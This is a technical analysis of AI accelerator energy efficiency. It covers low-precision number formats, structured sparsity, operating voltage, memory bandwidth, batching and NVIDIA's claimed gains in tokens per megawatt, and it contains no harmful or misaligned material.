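The choice of 4-bit format matters too. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, which run at the same speed on its chips. The MXFP4 version needed 36 percent more tokens to reach the same loss, which would use up nearly all of the 1.4-fold advantage that 4-bit formats have over FP8 on a GB200.

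Later runs were larger and used real 4-bit arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, again with the last 15 percent of the network in BF16. The run was stable, but a growing number of gradients came out as exactly zero, and by the end this affected 7 percent of the parameters. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and the excess disappeared when NVIDIA switched back to BF16.

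To test whether the number format was limiting the large model's performance, NVIDIA switched the whole network to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens of training and trained it on another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but the test scores did not.

For its next model, NVIDIA switched copies of the network from NVFP4 to BF16 at three points in training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the loss gap between these copies and the NVFP4 run stayed below 0.35 percent after 74 billion tokens in BF16. This shows that a brief switch to BF16 improves the loss little. The full run was many trillions of tokens long, so the test does not show what loss a run in BF16 from the start would have reached.

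*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, compared NVFP4 with BF16 in training runs of up to a trillion tokens. Its method combined the best parts of several 4-bit training methods. An 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss less than 1.2 percent worse than its BF16 counterpart, and a 30-billion-parameter model finished less than 0.81 percent worse. When every layer used NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the combined method.

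They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short tests of a new number format can therefore catch a collapse but not a slow loss of quality. This is a drawback because these formats are meant to make very long runs cheaper.

### Accuracy and energy when models run

Low-precision formats are easier to use for running a trained model than for training it, because running it involves no gradients. NVIDIA released its 120-billion-parameter model in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. The NVFP4 version uses 4 bits for most of the weights and FP8 or BF16 for sensitive layers. A search program picked those layers to meet an average of 4.75 bits.

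| Test | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 42.1 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal Bench) | 25.8 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| Following instructions over a conversation (Multi-Challenge) | 55.2 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Very long documents (RULER, 1 million tokens) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

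Across all the tests, the median NVFP4 score was 99.8 percent of the BF16 score. The largest drops in the table are about 1 to 2.5 points, on programming and on tasks with many steps, where one early mistake can ruin the later steps. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a later model in the series. Its NVFP4 version got the same score as BF16 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It scored 2.4 points lower on command-line tasks and 1.9 points higher on a test of office work. Differences of this size in both directions look mostly like noise. Jouppi describes a worse case at Google, where subtle quantization problems delayed the rollout of one model by months.

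A test score can also stay the same while the energy per answer rises. The Nemotron models contain Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text and update it with every token, so a rounding error in the summary carries over into later steps. When NVIDIA stored that summary in FP16 instead of FP32, in a version of the model with 8-bit weights, accuracy on a programming test held steady but the answers became 40 percent longer. Rounding the summary's values up or down at random brought the length back to within 2 percent of the original. NVIDIA noticed the problem because it counted tokens, and many comparisons of number formats don't include token counts.

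Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the GPU energy of 28 models that their makers had released in both BF16 and FP8. They kept each GPU fully loaded and ran seven sets of test questions. The FP8 versions used 27 percent less energy on average, and all but one used less than their BF16 counterparts. The median score changed by 0.15 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

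On a server with eight H100s, the FP8 versions used 21% less energy, a 1.27-fold gain in efficiency. The H100's specification implies a twofold gain. The measured gain is smaller partly because some layers stay in BF16 and partly because the server also spends energy on work other than matrix multiplication, including reading the model's weights from memory for every new token.

The energy savings from lower precision depend on keeping the chip busy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP8 versions of language models at different batch sizes, the number of requests a GPU handles together. At 8 to 16 requests, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median of 30 percent more. At 17 to 64 requests, the two formats used about the same energy. Above 64, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median of 11 percent less. Small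 batches spread the work of converting numbers to FP8 and back over fewer requests, and an underused GPU gains nothing from a higher peak rate.

Some measurements show larger savings. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), moving the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 from FP16 to FP8 cut energy per token by roughly 30 percent. In *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs used 42 percent less energy in 8 bits than in BF16. In BF16 that model takes about 140 GB, more than one A100 can hold, and the experiment counted the idle power of every GPU it used. The 8-bit version probably ran on fewer GPUs, so some of its saving came from needing less memory.

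Lower-precision formats can increase energy use on chips without fast circuits for them. In *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), which covers small computers used outside data centers, INT8 used about as much energy as FP16 at larger batch sizes, and INT4 used more because it ran slower.

The effect of moving from FP32 to FP16 is harder to measure on current language models because almost nobody runs them in FP32 now. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) reports measurements for two small networks that classify sleep stages from brain waves. FP16 halved the energy they used above idle, though the readings varied by up to 33 percent between sessions. FP8 was slower than BF16 on most of the layers tested.

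Taken at face value, a halving of energy use from FP32 to FP16 and a gain of 1.27 to 1.4 times from FP16 to FP8 give a combined gain of 2.5 to 2.8 times. That is less than the factor of 4 in the specifications and far less than Dally's 16. The combined figure comes from very different networks and covers whole programs, so it reflects a user's electricity use better than the efficiency of the arithmetic units. But it is consistent with the energy table, in which the energy used by parts other than multiplication falls slowly or not at all.

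### Bits, model size and training data

Rounding a model's weights makes it behave like a smaller model. Researchers express this in a formula for the loss, which *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives as

L ≈ A × M_eff^(−α) + B × N^(−β) + E.

N is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. M_eff is the effective size, which is smaller than the real number of parameters when the format has few bits. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As N grows, the middle term shrinks and the effective size accounts for more of the remaining loss. A format with few bits therefore hurts most when a model has a lot of training data for its size.

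*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that parameters and bits can substitute for each other in this way, both during training and afterward. However, adding parameters to make up for fewer bits requires additional operations, which use up part of the energy saved. The paper also found that converting a finished model to fewer bits can seriously damage it if it was trained on a very large amount of data. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by converting models of several sizes, saved at 20 points during training, to 2, 3 and 4 bits.

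A third study, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025), found that models trained in short formats from the start get worse with more training past a certain amount of data. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise that amount. NVIDIA's 25-trillion-token run is compatible with this finding because it used a large model, small blocks and BF16 for the most sensitive layers. The 8-billion-parameter model that diverged in 4 bits is also consistent with a limit, though sudden divergence and gradual decline may have different causes.

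How far precision can be cut also depends on the training method. Earlier work found that 4 to 6 bits gave the best trade-off between precision and model size for a fixed amount of memory. With the better training in *ParetoQ* (2025), 2-bit and 3-bit models matched each other and often beat 4-bit models that used the same memory, but 1-bit models were clearly worse.

Even with no loss of accuracy, each halving of bit width saves less arithmetic energy than the one before. In Horowitz's table, an 8-bit MAC uses 0.2 pJ for the multiplication and 0.1 pJ for the 32-bit addition. Halving the width to 4 bits cuts the multiplication to about 0.05 pJ but leaves the addition unchanged, so the MAC becomes only twice as efficient. Halving it again, to 2 bits, would improve efficiency by a third. Real tensor cores do better than this because they first add the products with narrower circuits, but those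 circuits also shrink more slowly than the multipliers. The move from FP32 to 8 bits cut the energy of a MAC 15-fold, but multiplication used 80 percent of that energy at FP32 and, by the same table, uses only a third at 4 bits, which leaves less to save.

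## Sparsity, chip area and operating voltage

Smaller transistors, tensor cores and shorter formats all lower the energy of an operation. NVIDIA's headline figures also depend on whether the company counts skipped operations, how much silicon it sells as one chip, and how fast it runs that silicon. Of these three, only speed changes the energy per operation for a network without zeros that the chip can skip. On one NVIDIA test chip, speed changed that energy 2.5-fold, as much as Dally credits to all the progress from 28 nm to 5 nm.

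### Two zeros in every four weights

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a running total, so a chip that can locate the zeros can skip those multiplications. Researchers had long known how to create zeros by pruning, which means setting a trained network's least important weights to zero. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, cite a case in which pruning removed all but about one in 13 weights with no loss of accuracy. However, such zeros are scattered and barely speed up GPUs, because GPUs read and multiply numbers in blocks. Removing whole sections of a network suits the hardware better, but in one case doing this to get a twofold speedup reduced an image classifier's accuracy by close to 1.5 percent.

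NVIDIA's compromise, introduced with the A100 in 2020, is the two-in-four pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Suppose a group holds 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2. Software sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero and stores only 0.9 and −1.2, each with a 2-bit label for its position in the group. To multiply the group by four numbers from the other matrix, say 2, 5, 3 and 1, the tensor core uses the labels to pick out the 2 and the 1 and computes 0.9 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0.6. That takes two multipliers instead of four, so the same tensor core processes two groups in the time one dense group would take.

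The specification counts all four multiply-accumulates, so the A100's INT8 rate is 624 trillion operations per second dense and 1,248 trillion sparse, with the same multipliers and rated power. Sparsity therefore doesn't reduce the energy used per multiplication, and it saves energy only if the network works equally well with half its weights removed. The example doesn't meet that condition, because removing half the weights changes the result from 0.25 to 0.6.

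Networks that fit the pattern do run faster. Mishra and colleagues timed INT8 matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that large ones ran nearly twice as fast in sparse form. Smaller ones gained less because they do less arithmetic for each number they move.

The space taken by the position labels reduces the saving more as number formats get shorter. Four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 44 percent, and four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, a saving of 38 percent. By the same arithmetic, four 4-bit weights shrink from 16 bits to 12, a saving of 25 percent.

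### Training the network twice

To recover the accuracy lost to pruning, Mishra and colleagues retrained each network with the zeros fixed in place. For the image classifiers, they repeated the whole original training run. Networks that locate objects in images train in two stages, and repeating the second was enough. None of the 20 main image classifiers lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy. The language model BERT scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both before pruning and after retraining.

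Networks designed to be small had fewer weights to spare and lost about 1 to 4 points. Rearranging the columns of each weight matrix to spread large weights across groups recovered the whole loss. One network that enlarges images scored clearly worse, with 16.6 on an image-quality measure where lower is better, compared with 14.65 for the dense version.

The second training run takes a modest amount of compute for an image classifier that will serve users for months, but a prohibitive amount for a large language model. BERT had to repeat its main training on general text because repeating only the last, short stage wasn't enough. Doing the same for NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model would mean training on another 25 trillion tokens. Mishra and colleagues found shorter retraining schedules, but the settings that worked differed from network to network. They also left open how pruning would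 affect models already trained to the limit of their capacity, which describes many language models now.

Shorter number formats offered the same speed as pruning with less trouble. The B200 runs at 10,000 trillion operations per second both in FP8 with half the weights removed and in FP4 with all of them kept. Four sparse FP8 weights take 20 bits, while four NVFP4 weights take 18, including their scale factors. NVIDIA's 4-bit language models keep nearly all their accuracy without retraining, so engineers have little reason to halve the work by pruning.

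Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that few programmers used the two-in-four pattern, especially in low-precision formats, because it reduced accuracy too much. They give no usage figures, but chipmakers' recent designs are consistent with their report. When NVIDIA upgraded Blackwell to the GB300, it raised dense FP4 throughput by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. AMD dropped structured sparsity for 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit microscaling formats on its MI355X chip to save silicon. Most language models that people run in 2026 probably get no gain from sparsity, rather than the factor of 2 that Dally assigns to it.

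### Rubin's 50,000 trillion operations

The headline figure for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, again includes skipped operations. NVIDIA lists 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training, and its footnotes mark the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. An earlier SemiAnalysis preview had described the 50,000 trillion as dense. NVIDIA compares the 50,000 trillion with Blackwell's dense 10,000 trillion, a fivefold gain, but the gain between the two chips' dense figures is 3.5-fold.

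Rubin uses zeros from the data instead of the weights. When a language model processes a text, it computes a score for how relevant each token is to each other token, a step called attention. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that add up to one, which the model uses to mix information from the different tokens. In a long text, most of the proportions are close to zero. According to NVIDIA, Rubin can convert the scores to two-in-four form as it loads them, without any pruning or retraining of the model, so the softmax and the matrix multiplication that follows work on fewer numbers.

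The speedup depends on the text and on how much time the model spends in these steps. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the softmax and the following multiplication run about twice as fast. If these two steps take 30 percent of a model's running time, the whole model runs 1.18 times as fast. NVIDIA also applies the scheme to other layers, which would increase the overall speedup.

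It is less clear whether the answers stay the same. Chu and colleagues describe a scheme that removes only true zeros, which can't change a result. At Hot Chips, NVIDIA described skipping values *near* zero, which is an approximation. A group of four with three sizable scores must lose one to fit a two-in-four format. NVIDIA showed benchmark scores close to the dense ones and two similar generated images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example. NVIDIA also said that operators have to switch the feature on, whereas Chu and colleagues had expected it to work automatically. Chu and colleagues expect people to use it much more than the old pattern, but say many engineers remain skeptical. Until someone outside NVIDIA measures the feature's effect, 35,000 is the better number for comparing energy.

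### A second die

NVIDIA had been building its data-center chips close to the maximum die size for years. In their Hot Chips presentation on Blackwell for NVIDIA, Tirumala and Wong (2024) list 815 square millimeters for the V100 and 826 for the A100. Because NVIDIA could not make a single die much larger, it built the B200 from two dies, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second.

The second die doubles both throughput and power, so the energy per operation stays the same. At the 940 W that Dally's figures imply for the chip, each die uses 470 W to do 2,500 trillion dense FP8 operations per second, or 0.19 pJ per operation. If anything, the link between the dies raises the energy per operation slightly. It moves 80 trillion bits per second at full load, so each picojoule per bit uses 80 W, or 8.5 percent of the chip's power. Sending the same data between two separate GPUs would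 take more energy, and Tirumala and Wong give energy efficiency as one reason for keeping communication inside one GPU.

An NVIDIA research project shows the same thing with many more dies. WikiChip Fuse's *Nvidia Inference Research Chip Scales to Dozens of Chiplets* describes a small inference chip that performs 4 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 4 W at 2 GHz. A package of 36 such chips, running at 1.8 GHz, reached 128 TOPS on about 110 W. Throughput rose 32-fold, but efficiency rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 TOPS/W, and the slower clock probably explains most of that gain.

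Extra silicon can save energy if the designer uses it to run everything more slowly.

### Why a slower chip does more per joule

In one clock cycle, a chip charges and drains a total capacitance C at voltage V, which uses CV² of energy. If it performs n operations per cycle, each one uses CV²/n, regardless of the clock frequency f. Slowing the clock at a fixed voltage lowers the power, CV²f, but the chip takes proportionally longer to do the same work, so it saves no switching energy.

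Running a chip at a slower clock saves energy because it allows a lower voltage, at which transistors take longer to switch. In the simplest approximation, the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock. A chip that runs 20 percent slower then needs 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the energy per operation and 0.8³ = 0.51 times the power. Two dies at that speed would do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed die for about the same power.

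The approximation fails at low speeds. A chip draws leakage and other background power regardless of its clock speed, so a slower chip spreads that power over fewer operations. Halving a V100's speed doubles the energy per operation that comes from its 80 W of idle power. Below some speed, slowing the chip further raises the total energy per operation.

WikiChip Fuse's figures for the research chip show how large the effect can be before that point. A single chip drew 30 milliwatts at 161 MHz and 4 W at 2 GHz. It does 1,024 MACs per cycle, so, counting each MAC as two operations, its speed rose from about 330 billion operations per second to 4 trillion. (The article prints the lower rate as 320 million, evidently an error.) Speed rose 12-fold and power 133-fold, so each operation took about 11 times as much energy at 2 GHz, 1 pJ compared with 0.09 pJ.

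### The 95.6 TOPS/W test chip

NVIDIA's best-known efficiency figure comes from a tiny 5 nm test chip of 0.153 square millimeters. Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues (2023) report running it at two voltages in *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator*. The lower one, 0.46 volts, is slightly below the 0.5 volts that Ho and colleagues cite as the practical minimum.

| Chip and test | Voltage | TOPS/W | Energy per operation (pJ) |
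|---|---|---|---|
| Test chip, one 4-bit benchmark layer, half the inputs zero | 0.46 | 95.6 | 0.010 |
| Test chip, BERT-Base | 0.67 | 38.7 | 0.026 |
| Test chip, ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 0.67 | 38.6 | 0.026 |
| H100, FP8 with sparsity, from the specification | | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| H100, on Dally's slide | | 9 | 0.11 |

Efficiency fell by a factor of 2.5 between the first row and the second. The squared voltage ratio, (0.67/0.46)², is 2.1, so voltage accounts for most of the drop. The rest probably comes from running a whole network instead of one chosen layer. Dally's closing slide in 2023 combines the two rows, listing the chip at 95.6 TOPS/W "on BERT". The BERT figure is actually 38.7 TOPS/W, with an accuracy loss of 0.7 percent after extra training to adapt the model to 4 bits.

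The chip could run at up to 1.05 volts. An earlier paper on it, *A 17–95.6 TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (2022), gives 17 TOPS/W as the low end of its efficiency range. If efficiency falls with the square of the voltage, 95.6 TOPS/W drops to about 18 at 1.05 volts, so the 17 may well be the figure for full speed. If so, the chip's efficiency varies more than fivefold with its operating voltage and speed.

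The test chip appears 17 times as efficient as the H100, or 11 times using the H100 figure on Dally's slide. Running BERT at 0.67 volts instead of the benchmark layer lowers the test chip's efficiency by a factor of 2.5. Using 8-bit numbers could lower it by up to another factor of 2, since the chip then does half as many operations per cycle. That would leave it at about 19 TOPS/W, still three times the H100's 5.7 and twice the slide's 9.

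Much of the remaining gap exists because the chip Keller and colleagues built is only part of a processor, while the H100 is a complete product. The H100's 700 W includes power for its memory stacks, its links to other GPUs and units for several other number formats, as well as leakage from 80 billion transistors. Their chip, at 0.153 square millimeters, has no room for most of that. The 700 W is also a rating, whereas Keller and colleagues measured their chip's power while it was running. Dally's figure of 9 would be right only if an H100 drew about 440 W at its peak rate.

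Running at low voltage also takes more silicon for the same throughput. At its slowest clock, 152 MHz, presumably at 0.46 volts, the test chip performs about 0.16 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Matching the H100's dense FP8 rate would take nearly 13,000 copies totaling about 1,950 square millimeters, more than two dies of the largest size, not counting memory controllers or links. At the chip's top speed of 1,760 MHz, 170 square millimeters would be enough. Customers pay for silicon as well as electricity, so NVIDIA has good reason to sell chips that run well above their most efficient speed.

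### Power limits on data-center GPUs

An operator can undo part of that choice by capping a GPU's power, which makes the chip lower its clock and voltage. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs do this to get more work per watt. Rubin's two standard settings are 1,800 W, which NVIDIA considers the most efficient, and 2,300 W, which is the fastest. Switching to the faster setting raises the power of a whole rack by 20 percent but performance by well under 20 percent.

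They don't say by how much. If voltage rises in proportion to the clock, power grows with the cube of speed, so giving the chip 28 percent more power makes it about 8.5 percent faster. Each operation then uses 18 percent more energy. The actual increase could be smaller, since part of a GPU's power doesn't depend on the clock.

Rubin's specification shows how strongly NVIDIA has favored speed. Chu and colleagues break its 3.5-fold dense FP4 gain over the GB200 into 1.4 times as many streaming multiprocessors, twice the operations per cycle in each, and a clock that rose from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second at 2,300 W, or 15 TOPS/W. According to NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, the fastest Blackwell chips reach 15,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second. If they draw 1,400 W, the top of the range Chu and colleagues give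 for Blackwell, they deliver 10.7 TOPS/W. On these figures, efficiency at rated power has risen about 1.4-fold, slightly less than TSMC promises from the move to 3 nm alone.

NVIDIA also says that its power-management software lets an operator install up to 40 percent more Rubin GPUs on the same power budget, with little effect on performance. Part of that comes from smoothing out spikes in demand, which cuts peak power in training by 13 percent but doesn't make the arithmetic more efficient. The rest presumably comes from running each chip below its maximum power. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data center using this software lists 40,000 GPUs, or 2,500 W per GPU for the whole building, including processors, switches and cooling. The listed throughput counts every GPU at its full 35,000 trillion operations per second. A Rubin GPU at 2,300 W would leave only 200 W for everything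 else, so the site probably can't reach its listed throughput within its listed power.

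## Memory traffic and the step from operations to tokens

Data center customers pay for the tokens that a language model reads and writes. Rubin would perform 35,000 trillion operations per second only if its multipliers were always busy. When a model writes a reply, the multipliers often sit idle while the model's weights arrive from memory, and the chip can use far more energy reading memory than doing arithmetic.

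### Energy per bit

Dividing Horowitz's 5 pJ for reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory by 32 gives 0.16 pJ per bit, and the other figures already given convert the same way.

| Step | Energy per bit (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Reading a small on-chip memory, Dally's round number | 0.05 |
| Moving a bit one millimeter across the chip | 0.1 |
| Reading a small on-chip memory at 45 nm, Horowitz | 0.16 |
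| Reading the stacked memory next to an AI chip | 3.9–7.0 |
| Reading conventional main memory | 20 |

Reading an 8-bit FP8 weight from stacked memory takes 31 to 56 pJ. The two operations that use it would take about 0.7 pJ on an H100, even if arithmetic used all of the chip's rated power.

The range for stacked memory, 3.9 to 7 pJ per bit, comes from figures that Google's engineers published in 2021. They predate HBM3E, the high-bandwidth memory on recent Blackwell chips, and HBM4, the kind on Rubin. HBM4 is probably near the low end of the range or below it, because the high end would take more than half of Rubin's power. The hardware site Wccftech lists 1.6 petabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 22 terabytes per second for each GPU. Reading at that rate would take 1,250 W of the GPU's 2,300 W at 7 pJ per bit, and nearly 700 W at 3.9 pJ.

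The same estimate for HBM3E gives 250 to 450 W out of 1,400 W. It uses a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second for Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, based on *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), which puts Rubin's bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's.

Links between GPUs carry less traffic than memory does. In a Rubin rack, their combined bandwidth is 260 terabytes per second, or 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, about a sixth of each GPU's memory bandwidth. At full load, the links would draw as much power as the memory only if they used about six times as much energy per bit.

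The energy needed to read a number from memory has fallen much less than the energy per arithmetic operation, which fell 169-fold between the K20X and the H100. Reading an FP32 number from conventional memory takes 640 pJ, while reading an FP8 number from stacked memory takes about 44 pJ, the middle of the range. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four in this 15-fold reduction.

### One token at two batch sizes

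A language model writes one token at a time, and each token normally requires a pass through all the weights. For each request, the model also keeps a cache of results from earlier tokens and reads all of it for every new token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives a cache size of about 500 MB for an 8,192-token prompt on DeepSeek R1, a large open model.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights in FP8 and each request has a 500 MB cache. Generating one token takes 70 billion multiply-accumulates, or 140 billion operations, which use 0.05 joules at the H100's 0.35 pJ per operation. Reading all 70 GB of weights once, or 560 billion bits, uses 3.1 joules at 5.5 pJ per bit. Reading the cache adds 0.02 joules.

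If the GPU serves 64 requests together, it reads the weights once per step and uses them for 64 tokens. Each request still needs its own arithmetic and its own cache.

| Energy per token (joules) | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 3.08 | 0.048 |
| Reading the request's cache | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Arithmetic | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total | 3.15 | 0.12 |

Batching cuts the energy per token 26-fold on the same chip with the same number format. It also increases the savings from more efficient arithmetic. Halving the energy of every operation would reduce the energy per token by less than 1 percent at a batch size of 1 and by about 21 percent at a batch size of 64.

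The example still understates the energy per token at small batch sizes because it leaves out the power a chip draws while it waits for memory. NVIDIA's B300 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes nearly 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's FP8 rate of 4,500 trillion operations per second, so at a batch of 1 the multipliers are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the chip drew its full 1,100 W, a token would use almost 10 joules at a batch of 1 and 0.22 joules at a batch of 64. Both figures are upper limits, because a chip draws less than its rated power while it waits for memory.

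The larger batch makes each user wait slightly longer. On the B300, speed per user would fall from about 110 tokens per second to under 80, because the chip must read 64 caches in every step.

Some recent improvements cut memory traffic without changing the arithmetic. Rubin's tensor cores accept weights that software has stored as 3-bit labels. Each label points to one of eight FP8 values in a table that 512 weights share, and the table brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. The multiplication still runs in FP8, so its energy doesn't change. But in the example, reading the weights at a batch of 1 would take 1.2 joules instead of 3.1. Ibarra and colleagues note that the format's accuracy will depend on how well software chooses the table values, since 512 weights share each table, while NVFP4 adapts its scale to each group of 16.

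Speculative decoding, a software technique with a similar purpose, uses a small model or an extra part of the main one to guess several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens. The gain shrinks at large batches, where the multipliers have less idle time for the extra checking.

### Bandwidth behind arithmetic

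The batch size needed to keep the multipliers busy has grown. The K20X's memory could deliver one FP32 number for every 63 operations. The B300 can read one FP8 weight for every 570 operations, so each weight has to be used in about 285 multiply-accumulates.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared FP16 throughput with memory bandwidth on the fastest NVIDIA data-center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Throughput per unit of bandwidth grew 30.2 percent a year, which compounds to a 14-fold increase in ten years. Throughput per watt grew 55.4 percent a year, or 82-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19.4 percent a year, or 5.9-fold.

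These are specification figures, but they fit the energy estimates above, since a chip can't raise its bandwidth per watt much faster than the energy per bit falls.

Rubin departs from the trend, at least in FP4. It has 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its dense FP4 throughput. Rated power rose from 1,400 W to 2,300 W, so bandwidth per watt improved 1.7-fold and FP4 arithmetic per watt 1.4-fold. This is only one chip, but it suggests that NVIDIA sees memory as the tighter limit for running large models. Memory latency, the delay before the first bits arrive, hasn't improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

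### Expert models and 72-GPU racks

Most large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, but each token uses 37 billion of them. A small routing network picks eight of the 256 experts in each layer for each token.

This design saves arithmetic and makes batching less effective. In FP8, one token on its own needs 37 GB of weights. If 64 tokens choose their experts at random, they wake about 87 percent of them, and the GPUs have to read close to 590 GB, or 9 GB per token. The saving is about fourfold, compared with 64-fold for the dense model in the example. (Real tokens overlap somewhat more in their choices. Patel and colleagues found 50 to 60 percent of experts active at a batch of 32, where random choice predicts 64 percent.)

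Once nearly all the experts are active, a larger batch adds few weight reads. An efficient system therefore pools the requests of many GPUs. Going from eight GPUs to 64 reduces the number of experts each GPU holds per layer from 32 to four, and eight times as many tokens arrive at each expert in every step. Holding fewer experts also frees memory on each GPU for the caches of more requests.

The GPUs then have to exchange tokens in every expert layer. In the H100's Hopper generation, NVIDIA's NVLink connections joined eight GPUs. The GB200 and GB300 racks join 72, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU. An ordinary data-center network offers 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. The 72-GPU group can use larger batches at a given speed per user, even though its multipliers are no more efficient.

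Patel and colleagues come close to isolating this effect by comparing the B200 and the GB200, which use the same compute die. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the 72-GPU GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, where batches are small, the advantage nearly disappeared.

### What the 2026 multiples compare

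Chipmakers now advertise tokens per second per megawatt. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so dividing a million by this figure gives the joules per token. In the results that Ibarra and colleagues analyzed, a Rubin rack produces 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt, or 10.4 joules per token, when each user receives 300 tokens per second. At 350 tokens per second per user, the energy rises to 14.1 joules per token.

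Energy per token can depend more on how fast a system serves each user than on which chip it uses. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two Rubin results from MLCommons, the industry group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804, or 161 per user. Throughput differed 61-fold, but energy per token differed by less because a lightly loaded machine draws less power. The difference in energy per token was probably still larger than most of the gains that NVIDIA claims between generations.

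| Claimed gain in throughput per megawatt | Systems | Model and task | Speed per user | Software or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Six generations | None given | None given | None given |
| 50 | Hopper and GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | "Low latency" | February 2026 benchmark data |
| 10 | Blackwell and Rubin | Kimi K2, 32,000 tokens in, 8,000 out | None given | None given |
| 10 | GB200 and Rubin | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | About 150 tokens per second | 2025 software on the GB200 |
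| 30 | GB300 and Rubin | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding sessions | None given | August 2026, awaiting review |
| More than 10 | GB300 and Rubin | Kimi K3, agent tasks | Equal on both, no figure | November 2026, awaiting confirmation |

The millionfold figure comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, published in March 2026. The paper doesn't specify the model, speed, number format or starting chip, so outsiders can't reproduce the number. Rated energy per operation fell about 900-fold, from 60 pJ on the K20X in 2012 to 0.066 pJ for dense FP4 on Rubin. Even over that whole period, a millionfold gain would need another factor of about 1,100 from elsewhere. Memory, networking and software could account for some of it. A poor starting point could account for the rest, because an old GPU that can barely hold a modern model produces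 almost no tokens, which can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

### Hopper to Blackwell Ultra

NVIDIA has published two different 50-fold gains for the GB300 over Hopper. Eassa's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* reports 50 times the throughput per megawatt, based on February 2026 benchmark results. NVIDIA's GB300 product page instead multiplies a tenfold gain in speed per user by a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt. Only the fivefold gain concerns energy efficiency, and it is a projection that compares the GB300 in FP4 with an H100 in FP8 that ran simpler serving software.

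Eassa's figure is based on InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on nearly 1,000 GPUs and updates as software changes. NVIDIA and AMD supply machines, and their engineers help tune the settings. The tests use random text without reusing earlier prompts, and they record throughput at many speeds per user. SemiAnalysis uses the power a data center must set aside for each system instead of metering electricity. InferenceX therefore provides independent measurements of throughput but only estimates of energy per token.

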